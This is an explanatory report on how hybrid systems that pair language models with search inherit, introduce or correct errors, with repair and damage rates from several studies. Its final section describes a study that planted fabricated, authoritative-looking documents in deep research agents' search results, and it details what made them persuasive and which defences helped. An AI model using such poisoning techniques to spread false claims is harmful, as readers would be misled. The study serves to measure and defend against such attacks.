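# How errors pass through systems that combine language models with search

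## What are these systems, and what does it mean for them to inherit an error?

A hybrid system answers questions by combining one or more language models with a search engine or a document store. A language model is a program that produces text from patterns learned in training and stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A closed-book answer draws on those parameters alone. Retrieval gives the model outside text to read before it answers, and that text may be newer or more local than anything in the training data. OpenAI's web search tool for developers works this way. The Research feature of the Claude assistant, described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), is a larger example.

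Search can supply a fact that the model lacked. It can also return a wrong page, or a right page that the model misreads, and the combined system then gives a worse answer than the model would have given alone. Deciding whether such a system inherits errors means comparing it with a baseline, usually called the "base model", a term that has two meanings.

People who train models use "base model" for a model fresh from pretraining on a large body of text, before instruction tuning (practice on requests and good replies) and preference training (practice on judgements of which reply is better). Elsewhere it means the model without whatever help a study adds. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) uses the term this way for a small model working without guidance from a larger one. A commercial assistant with its search switched off is a base model only in the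 second sense. To keep the two meanings separate, this report uses "pretrained model" for a language model before instruction tuning and preference training, and "component model" for a language model working as one part of a hybrid system.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a driver asks an assistant how long she has to appeal a parking fine in her city. The city's current page gives 21 days. An older page on the same site, written before a rule change, gives 30.

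The system first has to decide whether to search. OpenAI's newer interface lets the model decide, while the older one always searches. A model that skips the search answers from its parameters, which may hold only an outdated rule. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call this search bypass in *CIVI*, a set of test questions about government services.

If the model does search, it writes a query. A query such as "appeal parking fine deadline" leaves out the city, so the results may be about another place. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "search coverage gap" for cases where an agent never looks for the evidence that would decide the question.

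In the next step, retrieval, the search engine matches the query against its index, by shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. It can miss the right page because the wording differs from the query's, for instance if the city writes of "contesting a citation". Document stores usually cut documents into short passages before indexing them, which can also cause the search to miss the right text. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer said only "the country" instead of naming it, so the retriever scored it as barely relevant.

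Ranking orders the candidate passages and drops those below a cutoff. In another of Leung and colleagues' examples, the system was asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence. It had retrieved the passage giving H. Price's sentence of eight years, but that passage fell below the cutoff, and the system answered G. Torres, who had four.

An agent typically sees a ranked list of titles and snippets and chooses which pages to open. The likely mistake here is to take "30 days" from the older page's snippet without opening any pages. Liang and colleagues classify this as unverified source reliance.

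Once a page is open, the model has to find the relevant passage. The city may list one deadline for parking and another for speeding, and the model may pick the wrong one. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) has a category for the same error in long documents, where the model finds the right document but the wrong page. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, describe an agent that fetches one named section instead of the whole web page. This keeps irrelevant text away from the model, but they acknowledge that it can also remove context the answer needed.

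When the model then writes its answer, it may correctly give the period as 21 days but count it from the date of the offence, when the page gives the date of the notice as the start. Leung and colleagues classify this as a misinterpretation.

Adding citations is the last step. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent does this after the report is written, going through the documents to find the places to cite. The answer may now read "21 days" but link to the page that gives 30.

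A single wrong answer can involve several of these faults, because a bad query tends to produce a bad list of results, which leaves the model little worth reading. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding which fault to blame, and their rules differ. Leung and colleagues had annotators pick the earliest faulty stage. Liang and colleagues look for the earliest decision whose correction would have made a right answer possible again. Liu and colleagues give the model the correct page with search switched off, and if it still answers wrongly, they record a comprehension failure. They do this even if the model never searched in its original run, a case that a rule based on the earliest fault would classify as a failure to search.

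Papers also name and divide failures differently. Wang and colleagues distinguish retrieval failures, where the search returned no right page, from selection failures, where it returned one but the agent didn't open it, and synthesis failures, where the agent opened it and still answered wrongly. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) has only a retrieval gap and a utilization gap, and it counts some cases as utilization gaps even though the agent had found only part of the decisive evidence. Published shares of "retrieval errors" are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each paper defined its categories.

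### Four designs

Not every hybrid system takes all of these steps, and the order is not always the same.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages first and has a model write its answer from them. In fixed RAG, the steps run once, in a set order. The pipeline that Leung and colleagues built is typical. It splits documents into passages, indexes them, retrieves and reranks passages, and then writes the answer. As of August 2026, OpenAI's documentation described a web version in which a model without reasoning sends off the user's query and returns a response based on the top results. In this design, the model cannot request a better passage. If the 21-day page is not among the results, the model can only say that the information is missing or supply an answer without it.

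A search agent writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to stop. Wang and colleagues describe this as a search–visit loop, and OpenAI's tool has three actions for it, which are to search, open a page and find something within a page. The loop gives the agent a chance to correct an error. If it notices that the 30-day page has no date, it can look for a newer one. But an early error can also affect later searches. If the agent has already accepted 30 days as the answer, it may search for "30 days parking appeal" and find pages that give the same figure.

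A deep research system uses one or more agents to run many searches and write a long cited report. If there are several agents, the orchestrator directs the others and assembles the report. In Anthropic's design, the lead agent makes a plan, creates subagents with separate tasks, collects their findings and decides whether more subagents are needed. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) divides the work further: reader agents extract information from documents, an aggregator condenses it into a mini-report for each task, and a writer composes the final text. A claim can therefore be rewritten several times between the source page and the report, and the agent that writes the last version may never have seen the page.

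Adding agents also adds places where errors can occur. Anthropic reports that its lead agent at first gave instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists memory management (storing, updating and pruning intermediate findings) as a separate component, alongside planning, acquiring knowledge and writing the answer. The system can therefore lose a correct finding after an agent has made it.

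The remaining design has several models that could each answer the question. A router sends each question to one of them, perhaps a cheap model for easy questions and a stronger one for hard questions. A pool sends the same question to several models and combines their answers, by a vote or by having another model choose. A router can pick a model that fails when another would have succeeded. In a pool, two models that share a mistake can outvote a third that is right. Anthropic's system also mixed models, with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents, but it split the work between them instead of having them answer the same question. The designs can also be combined. For example, a pool may consist of search agents, and a deep research system may use fixed RAG for one of its sources.

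### Inherited, introduced and corrected errors

An error is inherited if it is already present in one part of the system, or in what that part reads, and reaches the final answer. An error is introduced if it appears in the final answer but the component being compared with the system did not make it when working alone. An error is corrected if that component was wrong alone but the system is right.

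Whether a system has introduced an error or inherited it depends on what the system is compared with. If the component model alone would have correctly answered 21 days, but with search it reads the old page and answers 30, the system has introduced an error relative to the model and inherited one from the page. Both descriptions are accurate, so saying that a system "inherits errors" means little unless the writer also says which part the errors come from.

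The point of comparison is the component model on its own, which answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Adding search corrects 200 of the 300 wrong answers but makes 35 of the 700 right ones wrong.

| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Wrong alone | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The system gets 865 answers right. Of its 135 errors, 100 are inherited from the model and 35 are introduced. It has cut the number of wrong answers by more than half, so it corrects more errors than it introduces. Yet about one in four of its errors (35 of 135) is one the model would not have made without search. The totals alone don't show this, because a system that repaired 165 answers and spoiled none would also get 865 right, and all of its errors would be inherited.

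This way of counting changed answers comes from work on model upgrades. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from wrong to right a positive flip and a change from right to wrong a negative flip. Its negative flip rate divides the negative flips by all the questions, which here gives 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%. The damage rate divides them by only the answers that were right at the start, which gives 35 in 700, or 5%. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that became right, here 200 in 300, or about 67%. Whether search raises or lowers accuracy overall depends on the damage rate, the repair rate and how often the model was right at the start.

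A flip can also occur in one part of a system without affecting the rest. *RAGFlip* (2026) extends the idea to a change of retriever, where a negative flip means that the new retriever no longer finds the relevant passages for a question. It separately counts answers that change from right to wrong. A negative flip in the retriever does not add to that count if the model was already answering the question wrongly with the old passages.

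Any such table counts an error as inherited whenever the model was wrong without search and the system is wrong with it, even if the wrong answer has changed. A model that says 14 days alone and 30 days after reading the old page is counted among the 100, although strictly the 30 is a new error. A language model may also answer the same question differently on a second run, so some answers would change between right and wrong even without search. That is a reason to run each condition more than once before attributing these changes to search.

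A system can amplify errors in three senses. It can increase their rate, so that more answers are wrong. The system in the table does not do this, since 135 is fewer than 300. It can increase their spread, so that one error affects more claims. If a research report gets a company's founding year wrong, the company's age is wrong too, and so may be its place in a ranking by age and a conclusion about older firms. It can also increase the confidence with which an error is stated, as when "I think it may be 30 days" becomes "You have 30 days", with a link. These can change independently, so a system could give fewer wrong answers than its component model and still state each of them more confidently.

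### Correct, supported and well cited

The tally records only whether an answer is correct, meaning that it agrees with the facts. An answer is supported if the retrieved text backs it up, and well cited if the source cited for each claim backs up that claim.

The parking fine shows that an answer can be correct, supported or well cited without being all three. An answer of "30 days" with a link to the old page is supported and well cited, but wrong. An answer of "21 days" from the model's memory, with a link to the city's home page, is correct but neither supported nor well cited. If the agent read the current page but linked to a different one, the answer is correct and supported but badly cited. OpenAI's tool shows only the most relevant references as inline citations and provides a longer list of every address the model consulted. A claim may rest on a page that appears only in the longer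 list.

The names of measures can be misleading. Anthropic's rubric for grading research reports has an item called "factual accuracy", which it defines as whether claims match their sources. This is a measure of support, so the 30-day answer would pass. A separate item covers whether the cited sources match the claims, which citation recall and citation precision also measure, and another covers the quality of the sources. Liu and colleagues score correctness separately, then compute the share of cited web addresses that belong to government sites. For a question about a city, they accept the sites of the city, its state and the federal government. The outdated page would therefore count in full, as would a federal page that doesn't mention parking.

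## How often does search repair a model's mistake, and how often does it add one?

Write a for a model's closed-book accuracy, h for its damage rate and r for its repair rate. With search, the model keeps a share 1 − h of the answers it had right and gains a share r of those it had wrong, so:

accuracy with search = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

For the model in the earlier 1,000-question example, this gives 0.665 + 0.2, or 0.865.

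Search raises a model's accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right alone, r the share of its wrong answers that search repairs, and h the share of its right answers that search spoils. Then (1 − a)r must exceed ah, so h must stay below r(1 − a)/a. Suppose search repairs 60% of wrong answers. A model that is right 60% of the time alone breaks even when search spoils 40% of its right answers. A model that is right 95% of the time breaks even at about 3%, because it has 19 right answers for every wrong one.

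If r and h stayed the same while models improved, search would help less and less, and it would start to hurt once closed-book accuracy passed r/(r + h), which is about 93% in the 1,000-question example. Search would also introduce a larger share of the remaining errors. With a repair rate of 60% and a damage rate of 2%, the model that is right 60% of the time without search ends up wrong on 17.2% of questions, of which search introduced 1.2 points. The 95% model ends up wrong on 3.9%, of which search introduced 1.9 points, or about half.

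Either rate can change, though. A better model may write better queries, which raises r, and may ignore bad pages more often, which lowers h. But the questions it still gets wrong may be about obscure topics that the web barely covers, which lowers r. Closed-book accuracy also depends on the questions. It is close to zero for yesterday's news in any model, so search has very few correct answers to spoil. A system that skips search when the model can already answer correctly avoids the risk of search adding a mistake.

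### The same model with and without search

Several recent studies tested the same models with and without search. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked four models 783 short factual questions about matters from before their training ended, and allowed up to two searches per question. The runs in the paper's current version date from August 2026. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025. One option was "not enough information", which they scored as wrong. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) includes a small test of two models on French trivia questions, using DuckDuckGo as the search tool.

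| Questions | Model | Right without search | Right with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older facts (Kale) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 52% | 85% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% |
| | GPT-5 | 76% | 91% |
| Recent news (Pathirage and Srijomkwan) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 26% |
| | Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 59% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% |
| | Mistral Small | 39% | 42% |
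| French trivia (*When Trivia Is Not Trivial*) | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% |

Search raised accuracy in every row. Kale also reported how many answers search repaired and how many it damaged, for the questions on which each model chose to search. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the 783 questions. Without search, it answered 243 of those correctly, and search made 33 of them wrong, a damage rate of 14%. It answered the other 438 incorrectly, and search repaired 295 of them, a repair rate of 67%. With 295 repairs, search could not have lowered the model's score on these questions, because there were only 243 correct answers to lose. If the same rates held for a stronger model, search would start to lower its score once the model could answer about 83% of questions correctly on its own.

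The counts for the other three models are less reliable because they do not match the paper's accuracy figures. If the counts are right, GPT-5 could have answered at most 365 questions (47% of the set) correctly without search, but its accuracy in the table is 76%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also searched mostly where it needed to. Without search, it was right on 36% of the questions it went on to search for, and on roughly 80% of the others. The commercial products that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested had even less reason to search on a second set of 200 questions, which covered widely known facts. Without search, all five models were right on 98.5% to 99.5% of them. At 99% accuracy and a repair rate of 60%, a damage rate of 0.6% cancels the benefit of searching. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on only 2 of these 200 questions, but on at least 90% of the news questions.

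A model can also search too rarely. Mistral Small was right 38 of the 39 times it searched for recent news, but it didn't search on the other 152 of the 191 questions with valid runs. It therefore gained only three points, mainly because it rarely searched rather than because search failed. The two selective models relied partly on wording to decide when to search, and they chose less well when a news question contained no year and no word such as "recent". The low score of Claude 3.5 Haiku may be partly an artefact, since the study could not rule out that its software turned some of the model's answers into abstentions.

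How many mistakes search repairs depends on both the search tool and the model. Kale tested this with 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training ended. No model answered any of them correctly without searching, so accuracy with search is the repair rate. It ranged from 61% to 71% with the search built into each product, and from 85% to 91% when the same models instead received a summary of the top two Google results. The Google version did better partly because it always searched, while the built-in versions skipped the search on 6% to 12% of questions. In the trivia test, both models used the same tool, but Qwen gained 32 points and Llama, which had started slightly ahead, gained 12.

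Search makes the largest difference on questions about recent news. Switching off internet access cut accuracy on *LiveNewsBench* (2026) by 17.0 to 74.5 points, depending on the model, and *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found error rates 31 to 46 points higher without search.

Retrieval can lower accuracy where a model already does well. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B alone with eight retrieval methods on eight multiple-choice datasets. On questions about one code repository, the model was right 21% of the time alone and 76% with plain RAG. On ODEX, a set of programming questions, it was right 88% of the time alone, and every retrieval method did worse. Seven of them scored between 83% and 86%, and the eighth, which used a weaker reader, scored 28%. The break-even formula predicts this pattern, although the two datasets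 also differ in the documents available for retrieval.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found something similar for numerical estimates. Web search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet by 140% and of Gemini Pro by 77%. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four models at the setting used, improved, and its improvement was not statistically significant. The experiment used only 25 questions per dataset.

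Retrieval can make many answers worse even when it improves the average. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026), retrieval raised average answer quality on all three datasets but worsened the answers to over 30% of the questions in one of them, HotpotQA. An answer's quality score can fall without the answer going from right to wrong, so this figure doesn't measure how often retrieval made right answers wrong.

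### When memory and the page disagree

Search repairs a model's mistake only if the model replaces its own answer with the one on the page. In one example from *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a model without retrieval dated the election of the first Australian prime minister to 1977. With retrieved text, it correctly answered 1901. When the page is wrong, the same readiness to switch can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

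Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how often a document corrects a model's mistake and how often it introduces one. They collected 1,294 questions in six areas, including drug doses, Olympic records and place names, each with a document that contained the answer. They then edited the documents to make the answer wrong by varying amounts, multiplying or dividing some numbers by ten, moving dates by up to a century, and changing names slightly or into something absurd. Six models, all now several generations old, answered each question first without a document and then with one.

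The six models took the correct answer from the document 79% to 90% of the time when their own answer had been wrong. When the model had been right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. (The paper's text gives 15.7% for Claude Opus, half the figure in its table.) Models also lost right answers by giving a new answer that matched neither their original one nor the document's. Counting these, GPT-4o lost 67% of its right answers when it read a wrong document.

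To turn these figures into repair and damage rates, one needs to know how often retrieval returns a wrong document. Suppose that one document in ten is wrong, that right documents never cause mistakes and that wrong ones never fix them. GPT-4o's repair rate would then be 0.9 × 0.90, or 81%, and its damage rate 0.1 × 0.67, or about 7%. On those assumptions, search would improve accuracy unless the model could already answer about 92% or more of the questions correctly without it.

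The further a document's answer lay from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. When asked without a document for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It switched to the correct 30 mg when given the original page and to a false 45 mg when given an edited one, but when the page gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. The models also switched more readily when they had assigned a low probability to their first answer. Both tendencies offer some protection against absurd errors but little against plausible ones, such as an appeal period of 30 days where the current rule gives 21.

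Newer evidence is more favourable but less direct. *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, reports that models which know the right answer tend to keep it when retrieval goes wrong, and that models trained to reason before answering handle such cases more reliably. This may be consistent with *ClashEval*, because ordinary retrieval failures often return irrelevant text, which is easier to disregard than a page on the right subject edited to give a believable false answer. Repeating the *ClashEval* design on current frontier models would show whether they have become harder to mislead.

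A model's instructions can also determine whether it relies on its own knowledge or on the retrieved passages. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the passages supplied, and to reply "Not enough information" if they did not contain the answer. The test had 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known facts. The model was right 83.7% of the time with no passages and 77.6% with ordinary retrieved ones. For example, it correctly answered that Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers when it had no passages, but replied that it lacked information when it had retrieved ones. When Fasolino supplied three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs.

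The runs without passages had to use a different instruction, so the six-point gap is approximate. Still, the results with irrelevant passages make it fairly clear that the instruction used with passages stopped the model from using what it knew, so every failed retrieval became a lost answer. That instruction also left the model exposed to false text. When Fasolino altered one of the three retrieved passages, the model lost 36% of the answers it had previously got right. It lost 72% when all three were altered, many of them because it declined to answer.

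### Which component do the errors come from?

A damage rate does not show where in the system the fault is. Leung and colleagues sorted errors in their RAG pipeline into 16 types and assigned each type to one of four components. They labelled 377 wrong answers by hand. They also built an automatic classifier and ran it on a larger set of 832, then changed the pipeline and ran it again.

| Component | Typical errors | Labelled by hand | Classifier, before changes | Classifier, after changes |
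|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking (cutting documents into passages) | Passages too short, too long or cut off from their context | 77 (20%) | 239 (29%) | 88 (16%) |
| Retrieval | Relevant passages missed, or results that match the query's words but not its meaning | 161 (43%) | 262 (31%) | 130 (24%) |
| Reranking | Needed passages ranked too low, or irrelevant ones too high | 46 (12%) | 59 (7%) | 28 (5%) |
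| Generation | Facts misread, invented or left out, sums done wrongly, or an answer given where none was possible | 93 (25%) | 272 (33%) | 288 (54%) |
| Total | | 377 | 832 | 534 |

In one of the generation errors, someone asked how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model falsely answered that the company had raised nothing.

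The human annotators attributed errors most often to retrieval, while the classifier attributed them most often to generation, by a narrow margin. The two chose the same component for only 58% of the errors labelled by hand. They differed partly because the annotators looked for the earliest fault, whereas the classifier started at the end and checked whether the model had received enough of the relevant text to answer. Of the 161 errors that the annotators attributed to retrieval, the classifier attributed 40 to generation. Both still placed most errors before generation, 75% according to the annotators and 67% according to the classifier.

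The team made modest changes, cutting documents at sentence boundaries and passing more passages to the model, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. The number of generation errors hardly changed, but other errors fell so much that generation errors made up more than half of those that remained.

These counts are limited in two ways. The questions were about particular companies, court cases and hospital records that a model is unlikely to know from training, so the classifier found only four cases in 832 where the model relied too much on its own knowledge. The scheme also has no category for faults in the documents themselves, such as when a system accurately repeats an outdated page about parking fines.

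Kale's annotators examined samples of wrong answers from web search and blamed the search even more often. For every model and both sets of questions, more than four in five failures came from a poor query or poor sources, and the rest came from misuse of good evidence.

To test how much harm faulty retrieval does, Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced retrieved passages at random, using 500 questions and a small, older model, FLAN-T5-base. Each passage had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of replacement. As that chance rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions for which the system had the right source fell from 71% to 56%. The average F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference answer, fell from 0.548 to 0.442. Muthyam gives a score without any replacement for only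 one of the four configurations in this test. In that configuration, F1 fell from 0.524 to 0.489 when each passage had a 20% chance of replacement, so the loss was gradual.

Yet retrieving more passages did not reliably help, even when nothing was corrupted. The system found the right source for 73% of questions with two passages and 83% with five, but F1 peaked at three passages and was lowest at five. Muthyam suggests that the extra text distracted the model or that the system cut off long prompts. The second explanation is plausible because the prompt placed the question after the passages and the model's input stopped at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the longest prompts may have lost the question.

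Muthyam does not publish a full count of errors by component, but the scores can be used to calculate limits. In the best configuration without corruption, the text given to the model contained the answer for 77% of questions, and the model's answer matched the reference exactly for 50%. The model was therefore given the answer but failed to match it on at least 27% of questions. That is more than half of its errors, which makes generation the largest source. Exact matching exaggerates this somewhat, because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. With 30% corruption, the answer reached the model for only 54% of questions, so missing text could explain up to about two-thirds of the errors.

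*QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) corrupted the queries instead, adding typing, spelling and handwriting-recognition errors to 20% or 40% of them in six datasets. The average F1 of standard RAG, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 41.8 without added errors to 38.0 at 20% and 34.4 at 40%. If the untouched queries scored as before, the corrupted ones lost about 19 points on average, nearly half their score.

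Zhang and colleagues ran the search and the answering step with different versions of the query to find out how typing errors did harm. The model did better when either step used the clean query instead of the misspelt one, and best when both did. A typing error therefore harms the search and the model's reading of the query separately. The study doesn't show which causes more wrong answers, because the team did not count how many came from each. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reports that retrieval turned right answers wrong somewhat more often for queries written by people, particularly those with grammatical errors.

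Correcting the query first can help, depending on the method. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to correct queries with the help of retrieved documents, and it brought the score back to 40.2 when 20% of queries contained errors. Asking a model to fix the query without this training lowered the score to 26.9. The team attributes the drop to the model changing words that were already right. The 26.9 figure may be unreliable, because the same method scored higher when 40% of queries contained errors than when none did.

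Studies disagree on whether most failures come from the search or from the model that reads the results. Leung and colleagues' annotators, Kale and *IRB* all attribute most failures to the search, while Muthyam's figures point to the model. Much of the difference probably comes from Muthyam's choice of model, FLAN-T5-base, which is far weaker than the commercial models in Kale's test and fails more often when given the right text. The difficulty of the questions also matters. Kale's questions each needed only one fact. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) used questions that require several linked facts, and found that even recent models often failed after gathering enough evidence, and that they more often left the evidence unused than followed misleading text.

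## What happens when the retrieved pages are false?

A search can work as intended and still return a false page. The models in *ClashEval* often gave up a correct answer for a false one on the page, but each saw a single document and had no way to check it. A deep research system runs many searches before it writes, so it could look for a second source. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether running many searches protects these systems from false pages. They planted documents supporting a false conclusion among the search results of six combinations of research system and model. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion when no document was planted, but 54.7% did when there was one.

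### How the experiment worked

The team took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a set of test questions for deep research systems. For each task, the team used its framework, MisKnow-Agent, to have the language model DeepSeek-V4 Pro invent one false conclusion with specific figures. One task is to explain how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion is that the chemistry program Gaussian gained a keyword in 2024 that solves the problem, raises accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already used by 92% of research groups in the field.

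DeepSeek-V4 Pro then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, in the style of a research paper, a blog, a news article or a social-media post. Each document named a source of high, medium or low standing, which determined the publisher's name and web address. The model was instructed to write equally well at every level.

People checked all 100 conclusions against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed work, and confirmed that they were false. Five language models with web search then judged each document "real" or "misleading". If any model called a document real, the framework rewrote it and submitted it again. The team kept only documents that all five models judged misleading, and screened those by hand for quality. They had planned 60 documents per task, or 6,000 in total, and ended up with 5,933.

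The team added the documents to the search results of two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, alongside ordinary web results, without publishing the documents online. It ran each system with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The team also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. Outsiders cannot alter that product's search results, so the team supplied the documents as local files and left web search on.

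A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own answer, not if it only mentioned, quoted or refuted it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro graded the reports. The same model had also generated the claims and powered some of the agents, which could have biased its grading, but its grades matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

### What made a false document persuasive

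The default condition allowed up to three documents per run, all styled as papers from prestigious institutions. Each of the other rows below changes one feature of that default.

| Planted documents | Adoption, average of six open-source combinations | Adoption, Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 61.0% | 54% |
| One document only | 54.7% | 27% |
| Medium-authority source | 57.7% | 46% |
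| Low-authority source | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social-media post | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open-source systems, one false document accounted for most of the effect. Adoption of the false claims peaked at three documents and was 58.3% with five. A single document had less effect on Gemini Deep Research, and sources of low standing had little. Gemini may treat supplied files differently from web pages, though, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

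Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect of style to presentation. Length may also contribute. The instructions specified 1,200 to 2,000 words for a paper and 120 to 300 for a post, so a paper had room for more apparent evidence.

The position of the planted documents in the search results hardly mattered. Average adoption was 66.2% when they were at the front and 64.5% when they were at the back. The lists had only ten ordinary results by default, so this does not show what happens when a search engine ranks a page far lower.

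Timing had the largest effect. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first list of results, and in 85.5% when the documents appeared in the last list before the agents wrote their reports. The team inserted the documents directly in both conditions, so the gap probably reflects what happened afterwards. Agents that saw the false claim early went on to read other pages, which could displace the claim.

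WebThinker benefited more than DeerFlow from encountering false evidence early rather than late. It adopted the false conclusion 27.7% of the time after early exposure and 87.7% after late exposure, compared with 53.3% and 83.3% for DeerFlow. WebThinker condenses what it reads into notes and drafts its report section by section, whereas DeerFlow passes retrieved documents on more directly. Condensing may remove some of the false evidence, but it doesn't seem to make the system better at recognising it.

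The team also measured how often agents retrieved planted documents separately from how often they adopted the documents' conclusions. In the default condition, the agents retrieved at least one planted document in 72% to 98% of tasks, depending on the combination. When they did, they adopted its conclusion 51% to 81% of the time. The more capable models were not consistently safer. Qwen3.5-397B had the lowest adoption rate in both systems, although DeepSeek-V4 Pro scores higher on the general capability index the paper uses.

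### Why did agents accept what their own models had rejected?

All three models that powered the open-source agents were also among the five checkers. So each of these agents that adopted a false conclusion ran on a model that had called the document misleading when asked directly.

The team kept only documents that all five models rejected, so the 100% rejection rate doesn't measure how often these models can spot false pages in general. It does show that each model could reject each of these documents under the checkers' conditions. An inability to recognise the documents as false is therefore a poor explanation for what the agents did.

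The filter removed any false document that could fool even one checker. The web contains such documents, and agents might adopt their conclusions more often than those of the planted ones. On the other hand, the planted documents addressed the exact research task, so the agents' searches nearly always found them. Most false pages on the web match a user's question less closely. The 54.7% therefore measures what happens after a false document enters the search results, not the share of ordinary research reports that are false.

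The likeliest explanation for the puzzle is that the checkers and the agents had different jobs. A checker received one document and had to search for its central claim. Its instructions said to answer "misleading" if neither its memory nor the web supported the claim, and warned that made-up documents often carry plausible web addresses. A lack of support was therefore enough for rejection. (The human audit used a stricter test, so the conclusions really are false.)

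An agent investigating catalysts had no such rule. It was looking for an answer, and the planted document offered one. Other pages were unlikely to contradict the document, since few people write about a keyword that does not exist. The agent would have had to search for the keyword itself and treat the lack of results as evidence that it was made up. The model's memory was unlikely to help either, because it has no stored answer about a made-up term that was not in its training data.

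### Two attempts at a defence

If the difference lies in the instructions, telling the agents to check should help. Zhu and colleagues tried this on DeerFlow by adding a paragraph of instructions to each task. The agent was to treat retrieved information as unverified and base its conclusions only on primary sources or on reliable sources independent of one another. Their other defence was a checking agent that searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report, then corrected, qualified or removed the claims that failed.

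Without a defence, adoption ranged from 60% to 76% across the three models. The added instruction reduced it to 37–57%, and the checking agent to 20–58%. Using both gave the lowest adoption for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, as low as 15%. For Intern-S1-Pro, adoption with both was 62%, slightly higher than with the instruction alone (57%) or the checking agent alone (58%).

One reason for the failures may be that the checking agent ran on the same model and searched the same altered results. It could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation. This handicap is realistic, since a false web page is still there on a second search.

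The results support the explanation only in part. A general instruction to verify helped, but adoption stayed far above zero, even though the same models rejected every document when they examined it separately. Zhu and colleagues conclude that systems should verify evidence when it first enters their notes and again when they write, but they did not test this approach. They also did not measure the downsides of caution. An agent that leaves out every claim with only one source will avoid some falsehoods but also omit some true findings that are new or obscure.

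### Where false pages come from

Many false pages contain ordinary mistakes or were correct when written, like the city's old page on parking fines. How often search engines return them is hard to estimate. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and had a model compare every page with a reference answer. 52% of the pages passed. A page could fail simply by not containing the answer, so the other 48% weren't necessarily false.

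Choosing sources carefully can reduce the problem. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used 55,393 queries to study the AI-written summaries that Google places with its search results. They found that the sites cited in the summaries were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results, although a credible site can still contain a false page.

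Other pages are false on purpose. A BBC journalist published a blog post containing false information and found Google repeating it the next day, according to Sims's *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*. In another test, scientists posted research in 2024 about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* reports that the listed authors and their institutions were also invented, and that the stated funders included the "University of Fellowship of the Ring". Chatbots later presented the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The blog post is the clearer evidence about search because Google repeated it within a day, while a chatbot could have learned about bixonimania from its training data.

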